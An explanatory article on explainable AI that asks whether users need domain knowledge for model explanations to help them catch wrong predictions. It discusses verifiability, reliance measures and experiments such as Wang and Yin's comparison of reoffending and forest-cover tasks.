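# Do users need domain knowledge for AI explanations to help them verify predictions?

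## What is a user asked to check when an AI gives its reasons?

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that develops ways to show people why an AI system made a particular prediction. Its methods matter most when a person makes the final decision, such as a judge who sees an estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, or a loan officer who sees a forecast of default. The reasons are meant to help that person notice when the prediction is wrong, but in experiments they have done so only some of the time. One proposed cause is differences in domain knowledge, meaning the user's knowledge of the subject of the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about the subject may be unable to tell a good reason from a bad one.

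*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes AI-advised decision making, in which an AI system makes a recommendation about a single case, sometimes with an explanation. A human then makes the final decision using the details of the case, the recommendation and any explanation. Verification means working out whether the recommendation is correct, and Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help the human do this.

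### What the different explanations show

Most explanations refer to features, the inputs a model bases its prediction on. These might be floor area and location for a house, or elevation and hillshade for a patch of forest. Hillshade is an index from 0 to 255 of how brightly the sun lights the ground at a given hour. The forest features come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Covertype* (1998), a dataset of 581,012 patches in northern Colorado, each 30 metres square and labelled with one of seven types of tree cover.

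Suppose one model values a 50-square-metre house in a village far from any city at $700,000, and another predicts that spruce and fir cover a patch of ground at an elevation of 2,300 metres. The cases and explanations in the table are invented, but Wang and Yin (2021) compared these four kinds of explanation in an experiment in *Are Explanations Helpful?*

| Kind of explanation | House price | Forest cover |
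|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Across all houses, location weighs most in the model's predictions, then floor area | Across all patches, elevation weighs most, then noon hillshade |
| Feature contribution | The floor area of 50 square metres raised this estimate by $150,000 | The elevation of 2,300 metres pushed this prediction towards spruce and fir |
| Example-based | Three similar houses and the prices they fetched | Three similar patches and the trees that grow there |
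| Counterfactual | With 120 square metres, the estimate would have been below $600,000 | At 2,900 metres, the prediction would have been ponderosa pine |

Both models have made the same kind of mistake. One treats a small floor area as a reason for a high price, and the other treats lower ground as a sign of spruce and fir. Most readers will object to the house explanations, because extra space should not make a house cheaper, but few will object to the forest explanations, which are just as odd. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's notes, spruce and fir are associated with the wilderness area that has the highest average elevation, and ponderosa pine with the lowest, so a climb to 2,900 metres ought to make spruce more likely. Most readers cannot even judge feature relevance, the simpler question of whether a feature bears on the outcome at all, when the feature is noon hillshade.

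The four kinds of explanation also give the user different things to check. A feature importance ranking describes the model's predictions overall, so it is the same for every house. It can lead a user to distrust the whole model, but on its own it hardly helps them find a particular house that the model has misjudged. Feature contributions, which *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) calls feature attributions, concern a single prediction, and the user can check whether each feature changes it in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, showed users these contributions as bars for and against the AI's prediction.

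Examples provide some outside evidence, since somebody has recorded the sale price or the trees. The user still has to judge whether the neighbouring cases resemble this one in the ways that matter. The loan study, however, used a distance formula to pick the three nearest past cases and showed the AI's predictions for them, which are weaker evidence than their true outcomes. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes the counterfactual method, in which an algorithm searches for a case close to the original that the model classifies differently. The user then has to judge whether the difference between the two cases would really change the outcome.

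Every explanation in the table could be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. Researchers have put much work into faithfulness, partly because popular techniques such as LIME and SHAP only approximate a model's workings. But even if elevation did drive the forest prediction, a reader can't tell from that alone whether the prediction is right about the trees.

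### Knowledge, skill and confidence

Domain knowledge is different from knowledge of AI, though the two are easy to confuse. A software engineer may understand how SHAP computes a contribution but not know where ponderosa pine grows, and the reverse may be true of a forester. In their entry survey, Wang and Yin asked about familiarity with the task separately from technical literacy and literacy about algorithms.

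Being able to judge a reason is different from being skilled at the task. Nearly everyone knows that bigger flats in better places cost more, but few people can estimate a flat's price accurately. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collects results from earlier experiments, including one on house prices in which unaided people missed the true price by $331,000 on average and the model missed it by $200,000. Those people could still have recognised an absurd reason for a prediction.

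People may also misjudge how much they know. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately. For example, someone who overestimates how much they know about house prices may reject a sound estimate. A questionnaire that asks people to rate their own expertise will measure some of this misplaced confidence along with real knowledge.

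### Counting the errors a user catches

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the AI's advice. Users overrely on the AI when they accept a wrong prediction and underrely on it when they reject a right one. Error detection means rejecting a wrong prediction. It should be measured separately from how often users end up with the correct answer, because one can rise while the other falls.

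Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no predictions in 20 cases and gets 15 right and 5 wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects one of the 5 wrong predictions automatically gives the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 15) | 12 | 14 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 5) | 2 | 1 |
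| Correct final decisions (of 20) | 14 | 15 |

The user's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but they catch half as many errors. They accept two more correct predictions and one more wrong one, a net gain of one right answer out of 20. A user who accepted all 20 predictions without reading them would also get 15 right.

When the AI is usually right, accepting its right predictions affects the user's accuracy more than rejecting its wrong ones. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of right predictions that the user accepts and *r* the share of wrong ones that the user rejects, then the user's accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. When *p* is 0.75, adding a percentage point to *a* raises the user's accuracy three times as much as adding a point to *r*.

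Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found almost this pattern in a real experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of the listings. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. People who saw both those verdicts and the explanations were 66.9% accurate, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the overall advice. However, they caught 35.4% of the AI's errors, compared with 43.8% for the advice-only group.

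All of these participants reported some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, though the study excluded professionals. Mishra and colleagues measured car expertise separately from familiarity with AI, and participants with more car expertise rejected wrong advice more often. This is a hint that domain knowledge helps, but it does not show that they made better use of the explanations, because they may have rejected the advice based only on what they already knew about cars.

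Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, gives a way to separate better judgement from greater willingness to agree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it with two numbers. The first, *d′*, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The other, *c*, measures the general tendency to accept or reject, with negative values for people inclined to accept. If *H* is the share of right predictions accepted, *F* the share of wrong ones accepted, and *z* converts a share into its position on the standard bell curve, then

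*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

In the 20-case example, *H* rises from 0.80 to 0.93 and *F* from 0.60 to 0.80. As a result, *d′* rises from 0.59 to 0.66, a trivial change for so few cases, and *c* falls from −0.55 to −1.17. The user agrees much more readily but is hardly any better at telling which predictions are correct.

Many experiments also record the user's answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this sequence. It allows two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, among those where the user was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept their own answer, among those where the user was initially right and the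 AI was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the user and the AI made the same mistake from the start. This is reasonable when studying the influence of advice, since the AI did not change the user's mind. But it leaves out useful evidence about error detection, because a visibly bad reason in the AI's explanation might have prompted the user to reconsider.

Simpler measures, such as how often users agree with the AI or switch to its answer, don't show whether users were right to do so.

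### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

Appropriate reliance usually means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and consider it a poor standard. Nobody can apply it until the result is known, and a sensible choice, such as going to the best doctor in the world, can count as inappropriate because it turned out badly. Identical decisions can also be graded differently. If two loan applications match in every detail and the AI recommends approving both, but only one borrower repays, then accepting the advice was appropriate only for that borrower's loan.

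Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate when the user defers to whichever party has the higher expected accuracy. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI has relied on it appropriately by this standard, even when the AI is wrong.

A user who considers only past performance will always rely on the same source, either the AI or their own judgment, and so can't expect to be more accurate than the better of the two. To do better, the user needs some way to tell which cases call for relying on the AI and which don't. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who leave a camera on automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow because they know it sets the wrong exposure there.

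The same paper shows that relying on an AI appropriately doesn't guarantee good results. In its example, Avery can correctly classify 80% of a set of images alone, Blake can classify 50%, and their AI is right on only 10%. The AI's explanations let both of them always recognise when it is right, so they accept those answers and classify the remaining images themselves. Avery gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, correct, and Blake gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. They rely on the AI equally well, and their results differ only because Avery is better at classifying the images.

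In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use expected accuracy to measure how well people rely on an AI. They look at cases where the user's own answer differs from the AI's and compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of any shortfall is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. If domain knowledge helps people use explanations, it should reduce discrimination loss. A person who knows nothing about forests can learn that a model is right three times in four and decide how often to follow it, but they can't use that figure to identify which patch it got wrong.

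Strategy-graded reliance is the fairer way to judge a person, but measuring whether explanations expose errors requires counting the wrong predictions that people rejected. In the 20-case example, a user who expects to be right less than 75% of the time alone, and who cannot tell which predictions are wrong, would be sensible to accept every prediction, but would catch no errors.

### Explanations that raise acceptance

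Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, but in the studies Bansal and colleagues tabulated, the AI alone had done better than people either with or without its help. In one study, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have raised their scores.

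Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants learned after every review or question whether they had been right, and they earned bonuses for accuracy.

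People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance, but explanations did not measurably improve the result. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted answer. The two figures were close because explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The same two effects appeared on the logic questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

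Book reviews were an exception, where people who saw the AI's explanation did about 5% better on its errors than people who saw only its confidence. Most of those errors were on reviews that people found easy to judge unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after a few glaring mistakes. They proposed this interpretation after seeing the results, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

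Few participants seem to have used the explanations as a check. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations when they described how they had worked, but only 17 described using them to test the AI's reasoning. One of the 17 wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times" and had grown cautious as a result, which is how explanations are supposed to affect users.

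Later evidence is more mixed. Berger and colleagues reanalysed 16 sets of results with explanations, including those on beer and book reviews, and found that explanations did not consistently make people better at telling right advice from wrong or more willing to accept advice.

Lack of subject knowledge cannot fully explain Bansal and colleagues' results, since their participants could judge about 85% of the reviews correctly without help. But everyone in the experiment had roughly the knowledge the tasks required, so it could not show what happens when people lack it. Bansal and colleagues noted that they had not explored user expertise, and suggested recruiting both lay and expert users for the same task. Such comparisons are still uncommon. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies relied on novices.

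## Why would an explanation need knowledge the user already has?

Few experiments compare experts with novices, so much of the case for domain knowledge is theoretical. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation of a model contains no evidence about whether the model is right, so the user has to supply it. Fok and Weld instead ask when a user can check an answer that they could not have found alone.

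### The task, the model and the gap between them

Chen and colleagues separate three things that a person might understand. The task boundary is the true line between one answer and another, such as the line between ground where spruce and fir grow and ground where they don't. The model boundary is where the model draws that line. Model error is the set of cases that fall between the two. If *f*(*x*) is the correct answer for a case *x* and *g*(*x*) is the model's prediction, then

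*z*(*x*) = 1 when *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.

People form their own approximations of the right answer, of what the model will predict (the model boundary), and of whether the prediction is wrong. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found that every quantitative measure in them tested one of these approximations. For instance, asking participants to guess the model's output tests their approximation of the model boundary. Someone can become very good at that without being able to tell when the model is wrong.

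How much an explanation can add depends on what the user knows about the task boundary. In what Chen and colleagues call emulation tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, developers train the model to copy answers people already know. In discovery tasks, such as predicting who will reoffend or spotting fake reviews, people don't know the answers. Most real tasks fall between the two. A person who sees a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" can reject the label without an explanation, so an explanation can help someone verify a single prediction only when their knowledge of the answer is incomplete.

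### What the model's reasons leave out

Most explanation methods analyze the model without using the true answer. LIME and SHAP score each feature using a simpler approximation of the model, and counterfactual methods look for an input that changes the model's output. Once the user has seen the prediction, the explanation adds detail about how the model behaves but no evidence about the thing being predicted.

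Chen and colleagues prove this with a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which others. In the diagram, the explanation *E* gets everything it contains from the model *g* and the case *x*. Given both of those, *E* is statistically independent of the correct answer *Y* and of the model's error *Z*:

P(*Y*, *Z* | *x*, *g*, *E*) = P(*Y*, *Z* | *x*, *g*).

When people can see a model's prediction, an explanation can help them judge the right answer, or whether the model has erred, only if they know something about the task. Without that knowledge, they can do no better than accept every prediction, so on a discovery task they and the AI together can't outperform the AI alone. If the prediction is hidden, an explanation can still help them guess what the model will predict.

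Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. A model predicts that a text is about sport and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn from this that the model links that string of characters to that category, but not whether the link is correct. Most people are in much the same position when a forest model's explanation highlights noon hillshade.

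The proof makes several assumptions. The model must have made the best prediction it can, so that the explanation contains no useful information that the model failed to use. The case must be independent of the data used to train the model. Users must process information rationally, without psychological biases, and seeing the prediction must not change their intuitions about the task. The proof covers only classification, where the model picks from a set of categories.

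The most important assumption here is that the explanation comes from the model alone. This is true of feature importance, feature contributions and counterfactuals, but not of example-based explanations that show true outcomes, since those are evidence about the world.

Confidence scores also need outside evidence to be useful as warnings. A model can compute a score for every prediction, but users can depend on the scores only if somebody has compared them with true outcomes and found, say, that predictions made with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. After that comparison, even the alien could tell the riskier predictions from the safer ones. Chen and colleagues suggest adding similar information to explanations. For example, a highlighted word in a hotel review could come with a note that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on that word.

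### Which features matter, and in which direction

Chen and colleagues use "intuition" for what the user has to add to an explanation. The term covers any knowledge or belief about the task, including mistaken beliefs. Intuitions can be about relevance (which features should count) or mechanism (how a feature affects the outcome). A user who thinks education makes people less likely to reoffend can object when a model treats a defendant's education as a sign that they will reoffend.

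The village house valued at $700,000 shows why a feature's relevance should be distinguished from how the model uses it. The model wrongly raised its estimate because the floor area was small. Floor area is relevant to price, so a user who checked only for relevance would find nothing wrong with an explanation that cited it. Knowing that space adds value helps the user check the model only when the explanation shows how floor area affected the estimate.

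Intuitions can also mislead. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word can be a real clue, strange as it sounds, because the hotels were in Chicago, crowdworkers wrote the fakes, and people inventing a stay are less likely to mention details such as a particular street. Chen and colleagues use "Chicago" as an example both of a feature that people know should not count and of a sound reason that people find strange. They suggest such explanations could expand people's intuitions, though a user who finds the explanation absurd would first need a reason to believe it.

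They also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

Much of that gap comes from the study's design. The researchers invented the predictions, half of which contradicted what most people would expect, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree. Participants who could see the word "education" had reason to disagree without looking at the explanation.

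A better test used 70 participants who had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They saw the same kinds of prediction with different features highlighted. They agreed 90.7% of the time when the explanation attributed income to education, for example by linking the high income of someone in their mid-twenties to a master's degree, and 83.6% of the time when it attributed income to age. The content of the explanation therefore affected agreement among people who had the knowledge to judge it, but by only 7 percentage points. The invented cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured agreement and not error detection, and Chen and colleagues say it does not directly test their theorems.

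### Checking an answer without solving the problem

Fok and Weld model verification on a class of puzzles that computer scientists call NP-complete. One such puzzle is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The time needed to find a colouring probably grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once. Computer scientists call the proposed colouring a certificate. Fok and Weld think that a useful explanation also makes an answer easy to check, as a highlighted route through a maze does.

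Certificates have limits even in puzzles. An invalid colouring doesn't prove that no valid one exists. A certificate also proves only one claim, so a route to an exit proves that someone can reach that exit but not that it is the nearest one.

Fok and Weld accept that verification always takes enough knowledge of the task to recognise a solution. For example, a person has to know that walls block the way to check a route through a maze. An experimenter can explain the rules of mazes and colourings in a sentence, but nobody can explain the ecology of Colorado forests that briefly.

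Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. At one extreme are tasks where no explanation could help, because the outcome has nothing to do with the features or the AI's errors are random. At the other extreme are problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. In between, an explanation can be useful if it makes checking easier, even if the user still can't check the prediction completely. They place most of the tasks that researchers study, including predicting reoffending, towards the unhelpful end. Whether a defendant reoffends depends partly on later events that do not appear in any file, so even a criminologist could not verify the prediction from the reasons given for it.

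On such tasks, an explanation may at best expose a serious flaw. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and the explanation highlights a smudge outside the lung, a doctor should worry. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps:

- **Plausible but wrong.** The AI can make a bad prediction for a believable reason. In their example, a film review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The model predicts that the review is positive and highlights the praise. Every highlighted phrase really is positive, so a fluent reader who looked only at the highlights would agree.
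- **Right for the wrong reason.** The AI can be correct even when its reason is bad, and a user who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. A more careful user, who knows that the answer might still be right, has to solve the problem from scratch and so saves no time.

Knowing the subject does not protect users from a plausible error if the explanation draws their attention away from the evidence that would expose it. The reader of the film review understands every word but can still miss such an error.

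### Recognising a correct answer in a group

Psychologists studied a similar problem in groups of people before researchers tested AI explanations. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which someone with the right answer can demonstrate it to the rest of a group. As Fok and Weld summarise them, the group must share a language or a system of mathematics, and must have enough information to reach the answer within it. The members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Laughlin and Ellis also found that a group could succeed on mathematical problems with only one correct member, as long as the solution was demonstrable.

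To verify an AI's prediction, the user needs enough domain knowledge to recognise a right answer, which is less than it takes to produce one. A layperson looking at the prediction of which trees grow on a patch of forest lacks even that. A forester has it, but elevation and hillshade may not be enough information to determine the answer. A list of feature contributions is also a poor way to demonstrate that the prediction is correct, because it shows only how much each feature affected it.

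### When faithfulness matters

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification is unfaithful because it doesn't describe how they found the answer, but it may still let a listener check the answer. By contrast, a printout of all the weights in a large linear model is completely faithful but almost useless for checking a prediction.

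This is convincing for certificates, because a valid colouring proves the same thing however the computer found it. It is less convincing when the user is looking for odd reasons, because an odd reason is a sign of error only if the model relied on it. If an explanation method wrongly reports that a small floor area raised the estimated price of the village house, a knowledgeable user may reject a sound estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore take as a premise that explanations capture how the model works, but add that this alone is not enough. For most explanations of house prices or forest cover, then, the user's knowledge helps only to the extent that the explanation is faithful to the model.

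### How much an odd reason reveals

Probability theory can be used to measure what domain knowledge contributes. For example, an AI might get 20 of every 100 predictions wrong, and an informed user might find its reasons odd for 60% of the wrong predictions and 15% of the right ones. These invented numbers produce both of the failures Fok and Weld describe.

| | Reasons look odd | Reasons look sound | Total |
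|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right predictions | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| All predictions | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Chance that the prediction is wrong | 50% | 10.5% | 20% |

The 8 wrong predictions with sound-looking reasons are plausible but wrong, and the 12 right predictions with odd-looking reasons are right for the wrong reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result as the table:

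P(wrong | odd) = (0.60 × 0.20) ÷ (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.50.

An odd reason appears with 60% of wrong predictions and 15% of right ones. Because it is four times as common among wrong predictions, seeing one multiplies the odds of an error by four, from 1:4 to 1:1.

Suppose a user knows nothing about the subject and finds the reasons odd equally often whether the prediction is right or wrong. The ratio of the two rates is one, so the chance of error stays at 20% whether or not the reasons seem odd. This holds whether the user is trusting and finds 5% of reasons odd or is suspicious and finds 90% odd. Mistaken beliefs can be worse than ignorance. Someone who distrusts every prediction that cites "Chicago" may find reasons odd more often when the AI is right, and would then do better to treat oddness as a sign that the prediction is correct.

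Acting on uninformed suspicion makes a user's final answers less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions are right, and an uninformed user reverses the 30 that look odd. They overturn 24 right predictions to correct 6 wrong ones, which leaves 62 right answers, compared with 80 if they had accepted every prediction.

The informed user catches 12 of the 20 errors by rejecting every prediction with an odd reason, but also rejects 12 correct predictions. They too finish with 80 correct answers, the same as if they had accepted everything. To do better, they need other evidence about the 24 doubtful cases. If they work those out for themselves and get a share *q* right, they finish with 68 + 24*q* correct answers, which exceeds 80 only when *q* is above one half. At 75%, they would reach 86.

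How strongly an odd reason suggests an error also depends on how often the AI errs. If the AI errs in only 5% of cases and the user's reactions stay the same, only 17% of the predictions whose reasons seem odd to the user will be wrong.

### Finding the error and finding the answer

A user who knows that a yes-or-no prediction is wrong also knows the right answer, but many decisions have more than two options. In an example from Fok and Weld, each image has 1,000 possible labels, so a user who knows the AI's label is wrong still has 999 to choose from.

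In this example, Blake benefits more than Avery from the same explanations because Blake is less skilled. If the AI is right on a share *p* of cases and the user alone would be right on a share *s*, a user who checks perfectly is right on *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* of them, assuming the cases the AI gets right are no easier for the user than the cases it gets wrong. That is a gain of *p*(1 − *s*) over working alone, which is 2 percentage points for Avery and 5 for Blake.

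Blake benefits more only because Fok and Weld assume that both people check equally well. In practice, someone who can label more images is probably also better at recognising a bad reason for a label. Knowledge would then help people detect the AI's errors but leave them less to gain from its correct answers. An experiment that measures only the improvement in final accuracy could show either novices or experts improving more, depending on which effect is larger.

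### Judging verifiability before the result is known

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from published experiments. For each result, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation enabled verification, according to Fok and Weld | Together better than either alone | Number of results |
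|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The three results in the middle row include those from Bansal and colleagues' experiments on reviews and on logic questions. The five successes came from experiments on trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia, and mazes, and from two experiments in which people questioned a language model about multiple-choice problems.

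The theory fits the table perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already public and did not set out a procedure for deciding whether an explanation enables verification. Some of their classifications are debatable. They classify the explanations for law school admission test questions as not enabling verification, although each question has one demonstrably correct answer and the explanation was a written argument for an answer. They also classify two experiments on multiple-choice questions about long texts in opposite ways. In one, people read a fixed rationale and gained nothing, while in the other they could interact with the AI and did better. Interaction may well have made the answers checkable, but someone who had not seen the results might have classified both experiments the same way.

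If researchers judge whether an explanation enabled verification by whether it helped users, no result could contradict the theory. The table also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task, because most of the failures involved predictions about things like crime, income and prices, while all of the successes involved questions or puzzles with definite answers. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) suggest another cause of negative results in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which is that some experiments gave little reason to expect people and the AI to complement each other.

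Researchers could make the theory testable by scoring each task against Laughlin's conditions before running the experiment. They could also show explanations to a separate group, count how often the reasons look odd for right and for wrong predictions, and use the ratio to forecast how many errors new participants will catch. The claim about domain knowledge is easier to test than the broader claim about verifiability, because researchers can measure what people know before showing them any AI output, as Chen and colleagues did by asking about age and education.

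Microsoft's design guidance page *Verification-focused explanations*, which is based on Fok and Weld's paper, recommends explanations that provide evidence for checking an answer. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's users.

### What an explanation can add for an imperfect user

Hullman and colleagues use decision theory to work out, before recruiting anyone, how much an explanation could help. They treat each use of an explanation as a decision problem with possible actions, possible states of the world, and a score for each combination of action and state. For instance, a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy does not know whether the disease is present, and an unnecessary biopsy lowers the score. They then imagine an ideal user who knows how often each combination of features, predictions and outcomes occurs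 and always chooses the action with the best expected score.

This ideal user gains nothing from an explanation. If *R* is the best expected score that a given set of information allows, *X* the features, *Ŷ* the prediction and *E* the explanation, then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *E*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, so it can't contain more information about the outcome than they do. The prediction is also a function of the features, so the ideal user needs neither the prediction nor the explanation.

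Explanations can therefore help only where real people fall short of the ideal, and Hullman and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect user. Misinformed users get less information from the features than the features contain, perhaps because combining many measurements is hard, and an explanation may make that information easier to get. Misoptimising users have accurate beliefs but act on them unreliably. They can compare the explanation with their own view of how the features work and use the match to decide how far to trust the prediction. Uninformed users know nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome, so they cannot judge either the prediction or the explanation. Only direct information about correctness, such as the probability that the prediction is right, can help them. In a blog post about the paper, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman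 calls it ironic that researchers often leave such probabilities out of explainable AI.

Hullman and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues about users who have no relevant knowledge, but they object to Fok and Weld's pessimism about explanations that only relate features to predictions. They argue that such an explanation can help without containing any direct information about the outcome, provided that it connects with something the user knows. The Bayesian example supports them. An odd reason that raises the chance of error from 20% to 50% shows the user where to look more closely, even though it doesn't verify the prediction. Fok and Weld's spectrum allows for such partial help, so the two groups disagree about how often it occurs, which only experiments can settle.

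Hullman and colleagues propose two estimates for judging whether an experiment is worth running. The theoretic value of an explanation is how much an ideal user improves by seeing the features of each case, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. The potential complementary value is how much the ideal user improves by seeing the features when they already have people's unaided answers. In their example, an estate agent prices homes using the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. These features reduce the ideal user's average error by 24.2 percentage points, but by only 9 points once the ideal user has the human price estimates, because those estimates already contain much of the same information.

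If both numbers are small, an explanation can't help much, and a failed experiment is little evidence about the explanation's design. The method needs known outcomes and an agreed way to score decisions, which Hullman and colleagues concede are not always available. For example, past data may be a poor guide for an investor choosing among unusual start-ups.

The estimates are also upper bounds, and they do not show which users can reach them. Laypeople's guesses about forest cover probably contain little of the information in a patch's elevation, so the potential complementary value of an explanation should be high for them. But they are also least able to tell whether the model has used elevation sensibly. Hullman and colleagues' third measure, the behavioural value, is how much an explanation improves real users' decisions. It can be negative, and measuring it requires an experiment.

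## Do explanations help more on tasks people know something about?

In 2021, Wang and Yin tested the claim about domain knowledge by showing people the same kinds of explanation on two yes-or-no tasks, one they knew something about and one they didn't. The first was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the second was to predict whether spruce and fir were the main trees on a patch of ground. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge of the first task.

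The explanations worked better on that task. But predicting reoffending and predicting forest cover differ in many other ways. Some later experiments compare more similar tasks, or people who know different amounts about the same task.

### Reoffending and forest cover

Wang and Yin had 782 participants for the reoffending question and 561 for the tree question. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The other groups also saw feature importance, feature contributions, counterfactuals or a set of similar cases. After a tutorial, everyone worked through 32 cases, and the model was confident about only some of them. For each case, participants gave their own answer, saw the prediction and any explanation, and then gave a final answer. An exit survey tested how well they understood the model and asked how well they thought they understood it.

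The study judged each kind of explanation by whether it helped people understand the model better, recognise when the model was uncertain, and calibrate their trust. The possible outcomes for trust were appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which correspond to appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance.

Wang and Yin found that many of the explanations met none of these standards on the task of predicting forest cover. Feature contributions met more of them than other kinds of explanation did on the task of predicting reoffending. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust even on the reoffending task, although people are thought to explain their own decisions similarly.

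One possible reason is that a counterfactual gives a knowledgeable user little to object to. Suppose a model predicts that a 45-year-old with five past arrests will reoffend, and the counterfactual is that the prediction would have been different with one arrest. Most people would agree that fewer arrests mean less risk, but this is equally true for defendants the model has misjudged. Feature contributions would also show how much the defendant's age lowered the predicted risk, and a user might think the model gave age too little weight.

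In 2022 a longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, brought the number of experiments to three and covered both a simpler and a more complex type of model. Feature contributions still met more of the standards on the task people knew more about, even when the model was complex. A simple model may just add up the effects of its features, in which case a list of contributions describes it exactly. For a complex model the list is usually a simplification, so the earlier result might not have carried over to one. The journal version still compares only two subjects, so the same objections about how the subjects differ apply to it.

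It is also puzzling that explanations of forest cover failed on all three standards. Calibrating trust by checking the reasons requires domain knowledge, but understanding a model does not, as Chen and colleagues' example of the alien shows. Recognising uncertainty need not require domain knowledge either. Feature contributions typically add up to the model's score for a case:

score = *b* + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ,

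where *b* is a baseline and each *φ* is the contribution of one feature. Suppose the baseline is zero, elevation contributes +1.2 towards spruce and fir, and two other features contribute −1.0 and −0.1. The total is 0.1, which in a logistic regression, a common simple model, means a 52% chance of spruce and fir. If the other two features contributed only −0.1 each, the total would be 1.0 and the chance 73%. Anyone can see from the lengths of the bars that the first prediction is a close call, whether or not they have heard of hillshade.

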